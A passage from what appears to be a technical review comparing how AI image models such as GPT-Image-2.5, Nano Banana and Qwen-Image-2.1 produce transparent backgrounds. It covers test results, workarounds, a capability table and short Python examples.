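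A generated image can match its reference by chance. If the instruction mentions a green jacket with brass buttons, a model could draw a convincing one without using the photograph. To check for this, a tester can swap in a photograph of a different green jacket and keep the instruction the same. If the jacket in the generated image doesn't change, the model did not use the photograph.

If a model kept every reference in about 80 per cent of 250 requests for each number of references, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Testing two, four, six, eight and ten references would take 1,250 pictures per model and 7,500 checks. A language model could do most of the checking, as long as people verified a sample of the requests with the most references, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

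## Rival models on transparent output, as of December 2026

OpenAI's current image models can return a transparent image when a developer sets one parameter. Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro apparently cannot, so their users have to remove the background with other software. Only one side-by-side test of widely used models seems to be public. In that test, 13 of 15 models scored zero for transparency, but it did not include Qwen-Image-2.1 or OpenAI's current models.

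### A test of 15 models

The results come from IMG.LY's *The Transparency Problem in AI Image Generation*. The company asked each model for stickers, T-shirt graphics and isolated objects on a transparent background. It ran each model nine times and measured the alpha channel of every file.

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 averaged 4.22 points out of 5, and Recraft V3 averaged 2.00. All the others scored 0: three versions of FLUX.2, four Google models, Seedream 4.5 and 5.0 Lite, Ideogram 3.0, Luma Photon, the first Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 1.5. These models put the subject on a white background or a checkerboard.

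A model that failed nine times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But 117 failures across 13 models suggest that the files had no usable alpha channel, in which case rewording the prompt would not help. Some of these companies may offer transparency through a separate mode or a background-removal tool, which a test of the ordinary generator would not cover.

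Recraft's score is harder to interpret. It could mean that every image had a flawed alpha channel, or that some images had a good one and others had none. In the first case a designer would have to clean up every edge, and in the second running the request again might be enough.

IMG.LY sells an image editor with background removal and recommends it as the solution, so it benefits from poor results. However, anyone can easily check the zeros by reading a file's alpha values. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. All three mostly involve solid objects, so they provide little evidence of how well the models handle glass, smoke or hair. The test also lacks some developers' newer models. Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1 and 3, and Unsloth now supports FLUX.3 Image Klein, a successor to the tested FLUX.2 models.

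### OpenAI's transparency setting

OpenAI has changed which models support transparency several times. GPT Image 1.5 supported it, but GPT-Image-2 at first did not, and Cloudflare told developers in *GPT Image 2* to use the older model for transparent PNGs. OpenAI added the feature to GPT-Image-2 as a preview on 21 August 2026 and withdrew it on 30 September, according to APIYI, a company that resells access to image models. APIYI sent GPT-Image-2 21 requests for transparent images on 15 October, and OpenAI's system rejected them all. Code written for the preview therefore no longer works unless the developer changes the model name.

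The replacements are two versions of GPT-Image-2.5: Sunburst, for precise edits, and Flare, for faster work. In early December, OpenAI's guide also introduced GPT-Image-2.6 versions of both. It gives the same transparency setting for Sunburst and Flare without distinguishing between 2.5 and 2.6. A request in Python looks like this:

```
result = client.images.generate(
    model="gpt-image-2.5-flare",
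    prompt="A red paper lantern with a gold tassel",
    background="transparent",
    output_format="png",
)
```

The output format can also be WebP. OpenAI's developer reference, *Images*, lists two other values for the background, "opaque" and "auto", which leaves the choice to the model.

The setting guarantees an alpha channel but not an empty background. On 11 September, APIYI made 30 requests to Sunburst and found that when the prompt or a reference image contained a full scene, the model still generated that scene. Transparency cost nothing extra, but raising the quality setting from medium to high used four times as many image tokens without making transparency more reliable.

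APIYI recommends ending the prompt with a request for an isolated subject on a transparent background, whereas OpenAI advised users of the GPT-Image-2 preview not to describe the background at all. The wording matters either way, but OpenAI's setting always produces a file with an alpha channel, which is a clear advantage over Qwen-Image-2.1's reliance on the prompt.

#### Faults in the August preview

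OpenAI does not appear to have published how its models produce the alpha channel. APIYI calls the 2.5 models' transparent output native, but as a reseller it may not know whether a separate program removes the background after the model generates the image.

Developers examined files from the GPT-Image-2 preview in the forum thread *Transparent backgrounds are now available in preview for GPT-Image-2 in the API*. One found that areas that should have been solid had alpha values between 252 and 254, mostly 253, instead of 255. At 253, switching the background from black to white changes each colour channel by

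(1 − 253/255) × 255 = 2

Few people would notice a change of 2 on a scale of 255, but a program that looks for fully opaque pixels would find none. Raising every alpha value of 250 or more to 255 fixes the problem. Qwen-Image-2.1 could have the same fault, because any network that predicts opacity as a continuous number can fall slightly short of the maximum.

The same developer saw a thin grey halo around objects. Removing the alpha channel revealed a wider grey border with more of a picture beyond it. The developer suspected that OpenAI's system generates an object on a plain colour and then removes that colour. The hidden picture doesn't show whether this is right, because a model with native transparency also has to store some colour in invisible pixels. The slightly uneven alpha values suggest that a neural network produced them rather than a simple colour filter, but that network could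 be either the image model or a separate matting program.

The preview made a more serious error in editing, when the developer supplied an RGBA picture of see-through dice and asked for one die to change from red to orange while staying see-through. The dice came back opaque. Another picture in the thread, of a penguin, had a partly transparent shadow, so the preview could sometimes produce partial transparency. Another developer tried product photographs and found the edges cleaner than expected, with occasional errors on complex subjects. These are single examples from a preview, and nobody seems to have published the same tests for GPT-Image-2.5.

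### Workarounds for Google's models

Google's guide *Nano Banana image generation* says developers can request a PNG file, but the file may still be fully opaque. The guide's example prompt for an icon asks for a white background. In *How can I make the background transparent?*, the user Joschi_Ruhrpott reported that Nano Banana Pro painted tiles instead of making the background transparent. In *Please restore PNG download / output option for Nano Banana 2*, another user complained that Google's AI Studio returned only JPEG files, which can't store transparency. Both reports are consistent with the zeros in IMG.LY's results. Whether Nano Banana 2.1 or 3 has native transparency is unconfirmed.

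Users have found two ways around this. Schmid (2026), in *Transparent PNG Stickers with Nano Banana Pro and Gemini interactions API*, generates the sticker on a bright green background. A program then deletes the green pixels, identified by hue, saturation and brightness, and cleans up the edges. This works for a solid sticker that contains no green. However, white smoke with an opacity of 0.5 becomes (128, 255, 128) over pure green. Deleting those pixels removes the smoke, and keeping them unchanged leaves it green.

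The second workaround uses two backgrounds. Replicate's *Nano Banana 2 Transparent* generates the subject on white, then asks the model to edit the background to black. It then calculates each pixel's opacity from the pair, as a photographer could with two pictures of a real glass:

α = 1 − (*C*_white − *C*_black) / 255

The object's own colour is then *C*_black / α. The calculation is exact only if the edit leaves the subject unchanged, but the model redraws the whole picture.

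If the edit shifts a product label one pixel to the right, pixels along one side of a dark letter might have a brightness of 240 in the white version, where they show the label, and 20 in the black version, where they show the letter. The formula gives these pixels an opacity of 1 − (240 − 20)/255 = 0.14, so the solid label gets an almost transparent line beside the letter. Aligning the two pictures first could reduce such errors, but it can't correct a letter that the model has redrawn in a different shape.

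The method also takes two requests per image. At the $0.10 per image that IMG.LY lists for Nano Banana 2, two requests cost about $0.20, compared with $0.12 for GPT Image 1.5. *Nano Banana 2 Background Remove*, by jide, applies the method to existing photographs. jide promises better results on glass, smoke, hair and shadows than three ordinary background removers give. The method's mathematics makes this plausible for glass, but the claim comes from the tool's maker.

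### Four abilities compared

In the table, "by the model" means that the developer says the model generates transparency natively. The entries for Google, FLUX.2, Seedream and Ideogram apply only to the versions that IMG.LY tested.

| Model | How it makes alpha | Generates from text | Edits an RGBA image | Extracts a subject | Returns several layers | Download and commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
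| Qwen-Image-2.1 | By the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weights; commercial use needs a separate licence |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | By the model | Poorly | By hand, after splitting | Yes, as a layer | Yes | Weights; Apache 2.0 permits commercial use |
| Wan2.7-Image | By the model | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No weights |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | Undisclosed | Yes | Returns RGBA; may lose existing transparency | Yes, by redrawing | Unconfirmed | No weights; OpenAI's terms apply |
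| Recraft V3 | Unconfirmed | Partly | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Hosted service |
| Nano Banana 2 and Pro | Left to the user | No | No | With other software | No | No weights; Google's terms apply |
| FLUX.2 | Left to the user | No | Unconfirmed | With other software | Unconfirmed | Weights; terms depend on the version |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite, Ideogram 3.0 | Unconfirmed | No in IMG.LY's test | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Hosted services |

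IMG.LY did not test Adobe Firefly, and it is unconfirmed whether Firefly's image generator returns an alpha channel or relies on a separate background-removal step.

Qwen-Image-2.1 is the only model in the table whose developer lists all three of generation, RGBA editing and extraction, but nobody seems to have measured how well it does them. Cornelißen explains that businesses must email the Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory to request a commercial licence. A company that needs transparent logos quickly may find OpenAI's paid service easier to use, although the company can't run that model on its own computers.

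Of these models, only Qwen-Image-Layered is confirmed to return several layers. For logos and icons, OpenAI's SVG files are a partial substitute. They store shapes as outlines instead of pixels, and a designer can recolour or move one shape without affecting the others. However, OpenAI's SVG files contain no pixel images, so they don't suit a photograph of a jacket.

Designers who combine generated transparent elements with their own artwork may also have to consider watermarks. A developer in the OpenAI thread warned that one generated element could cause a checking tool to label a whole hand-painted scene as AI-made. Google also puts its invisible SynthID watermark in every image from the Nano Banana models.

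### Background remover or native output

For an existing photograph of a solid object, a dedicated background remover such as rembg, remove.bg or BiRefNet is usually better than Qwen-Image-2.1 or GPT-Image-2.5, because it can leave opaque pixels untouched while those models redraw the object. APIYI sells access to OpenAI's models but recommends a separate remover when a customer needs an exact cut-out.

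Speed matters most for large batches. A typical background remover runs a fairly small network once per picture, while Qwen-Image-2.1 runs a 7-billion-parameter transformer 40 times. Qwen-Image-2.1 would take about 83 hours to process 10,000 product photographs at 30 seconds each, the upper end of Martindale's figure for an RTX 3090. A remover that took one second each would finish in under three hours. Turbo would narrow the gap, but the shop would still have to check all 10,000 pictures because the model redraws each product.

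Native transparent output is more useful for creating a new image. The model can generate the opacity of a wine glass or a cloud of smoke along with the image, whereas a background remover has to estimate it from a flat picture. Native output can also keep a soft shadow or glow, which a remover may delete as part of the background. Participants in Zhang and Agrawala's 2024 study strongly preferred native output to automatic matting, but removers have improved since then.

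For text, the better method depends on whether the letters already exist. A background remover can barely detect white letters on a white background, and it may fill in the tiny gaps inside letters such as "e" and "a". A model with native transparency can avoid both problems because it generates the letters without a background. If the letters already exist in a photograph or a company logo, a remover is safer because redrawing them risks a spelling mistake or a slightly different typeface.

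The difference is small for stickers and other solid objects. Almost any image model can draw the object on a plain background in a contrasting colour, which a background-removal tool can then easily remove. Even the models that scored zero in IMG.LY's test can produce good stickers this way.

It is also possible to combine the two approaches. If Qwen-Image-2.1 extracts a glass bottle with a paper label without moving it, a program can take the solid parts from the original photograph and the glass from the model's version:

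```
alpha = cutout.getchannel("A")
solid = alpha.point(lambda a: 255 if a >= 250 else 0)
result = Image.composite(photo.convert("RGBA"), cutout, solid)
```

"Photo" is the original and "cutout" is the model's RGBA output at the same size. The label keeps its original pixels, and the glass keeps the opacity the model generated. The method can't correct glass that the model wrongly made opaque, because the program would copy the old background along with the glass.
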